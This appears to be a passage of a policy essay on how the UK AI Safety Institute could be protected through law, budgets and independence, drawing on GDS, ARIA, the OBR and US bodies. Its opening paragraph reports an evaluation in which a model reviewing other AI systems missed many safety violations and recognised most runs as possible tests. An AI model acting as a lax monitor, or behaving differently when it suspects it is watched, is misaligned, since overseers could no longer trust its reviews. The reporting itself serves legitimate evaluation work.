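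Faisal also gives some of the evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued the computing its research agents used in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. AISI tested whether OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could be trusted to review other AI systems' work. The model missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. It identified 85% of runs as possible tests, so even these results may not show how it would behave in ordinary use.

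Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day, credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset" (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The government published the letter that afternoon. This is a good sign for AISI's influence, because its directors could take a frightening message straight to the prime minister and have it published within a day.

The letter is weaker evidence of independence, because it supported a policy Burnham had already chosen. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A harder test would be a letter criticising the government, for example one saying that ministers had approved an unsafe AI system for the benefits office. There is no public record of such a letter, and in AISI's present position, ministers could decide not to publish one.

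Burnham's enthusiasm also brings AISI new work. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will propose international safety standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, offer its expertise to other countries and help companies evaluate their models. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. AISI will get only part of the £500 million that the Budget provided for a group of projects including testing, cyber defence and protection for schools and hospitals.

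Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to grow in some directions, such as helping private British testing firms become trusted suppliers, but warn against overstretching its technical staff. GDS's experience with Verify supports the warning. A popular team gets given more tasks, and if it fails at a less important one, its opponents can use the failure to argue against the whole team.

AISI in late 2026 looks worryingly like GDS in 2014, with an excellent reputation and a powerful sponsor but no statutory basis. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that his timetable for AI safeguards could change dramatically. Unlike GDS, AISI does not control other departments' budgets, so it has made fewer enemies in Whitehall. The companies it tests and the American government are more likely to cause it trouble.

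### Laws, budgets and distance from ministers

Governments can protect a technical body by writing it into law, promising it several years of funding or putting it beyond ministers' direct control, but each of these protections has recently failed somewhere.

A law prevents an office from being closed quietly, but the office can still lose most of what made it useful. Congress created an independent testing office at the Pentagon in the 1980s and made it responsible for live-fire tests in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about an armoured vehicle. The office still exists, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed cutting $300 million from it, and Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes the end of its public reports. Something similar happened at CAISSI, which had no such law.

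Laws also take time. Britain announced ARIA, its agency for high-risk research, in February 2021. Parliament passed the act a year later, and the agency began work in January 2023. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in October 2023 and opened it the following week, although it grew out of a taskforce that was a few months old. An institute that had waited for a law in 2023 would have opened too late to test many of the models AISI tested. But the law gave ARIA unusual security. No minister can dissolve it for ten years, and the act exempts it from the ordinary purchasing rules and from freedom of information requests. The exemption from information requests would be bad for a testing institute, whose credibility depends on outsiders being able to check its work.

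A government can set up a body quickly and give it a legal basis later. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces Britain's official economic forecasts, began as an interim body within days of a new government taking office in May 2010. Parliament gave it a legal basis ten months later. AISI has in effect been an interim body for three years.

Multi-year budgets are quicker to arrange but easier to undo. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for supercomputers and AI research computing, saying they had never set the money aside. It later revived some of the plans. A four-year budget helps AISI hire and sign contracts, but GDS got its largest settlement just as it was losing its power. In the United States, Congress normally votes on money every year, so CAISI cannot count on even a multi-year budget.

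Distance from ministers is the protection with the greatest drawbacks for a testing institute, because AISI gains a lot from being close to them. Its directors can write to the prime minister, and intelligence agencies can share secrets with it more easily than with an outside body. Legal independence can also be fragile. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, has a board whose members serve six-year terms under the law that created it. In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member, and Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reports that the agency then had no board, director or deputy director.

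Independence did more good in Britain in September 2022, when the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which had offered to prepare one. The office could not make him wait. But people had come to expect its forecasts at regular times, and the absence of this one became one of the reasons investors distrusted the plan. In 2024 Parliament gave the office the right to publish its own assessment if a chancellor again announced such large measures without a forecast.

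A legal duty to publish is the most promising protection for a testing institute, and it needs only a short law. If AISI or CAISSI had to publish something about every major model within a fixed time, with secret details removed, people would notice when a report was missing. A public commitment would be quicker to arrange and would still help, but CAISSI's experience shows how easily a government can drop a practice that no law requires. The duty would cause little delay, since AISI already publishes within days when it wants to.

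This record is the best support so far for the reform-first view. The exemptions behind GDS's power, and those behind the US Digital Service and 18F, depended on patrons, and AISI's special hiring arrangements could disappear in the same way. But the view is too pessimistic about exemptions that legislators write into law, as NIST's pay system shows. General reform of hiring and purchasing also would not have saved 18F from officials who wanted it gone. A weaker form of the in-house view still holds, because some public technical bodies have lasted for decades and AISI has continued after two of the prime ministers it worked under left office. There is also a little more support for the wrong-comparison view, since the laboratory in this group lasted much better than the digital teams did.

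CAISSI is the most useful example for the private-testing view. An American administration cannot remove the head of METR in four days or order it to stop publishing. But it could pressure a private tester that needed a government licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would issue those licences, and it has been unable to keep a director at its own testing centre.
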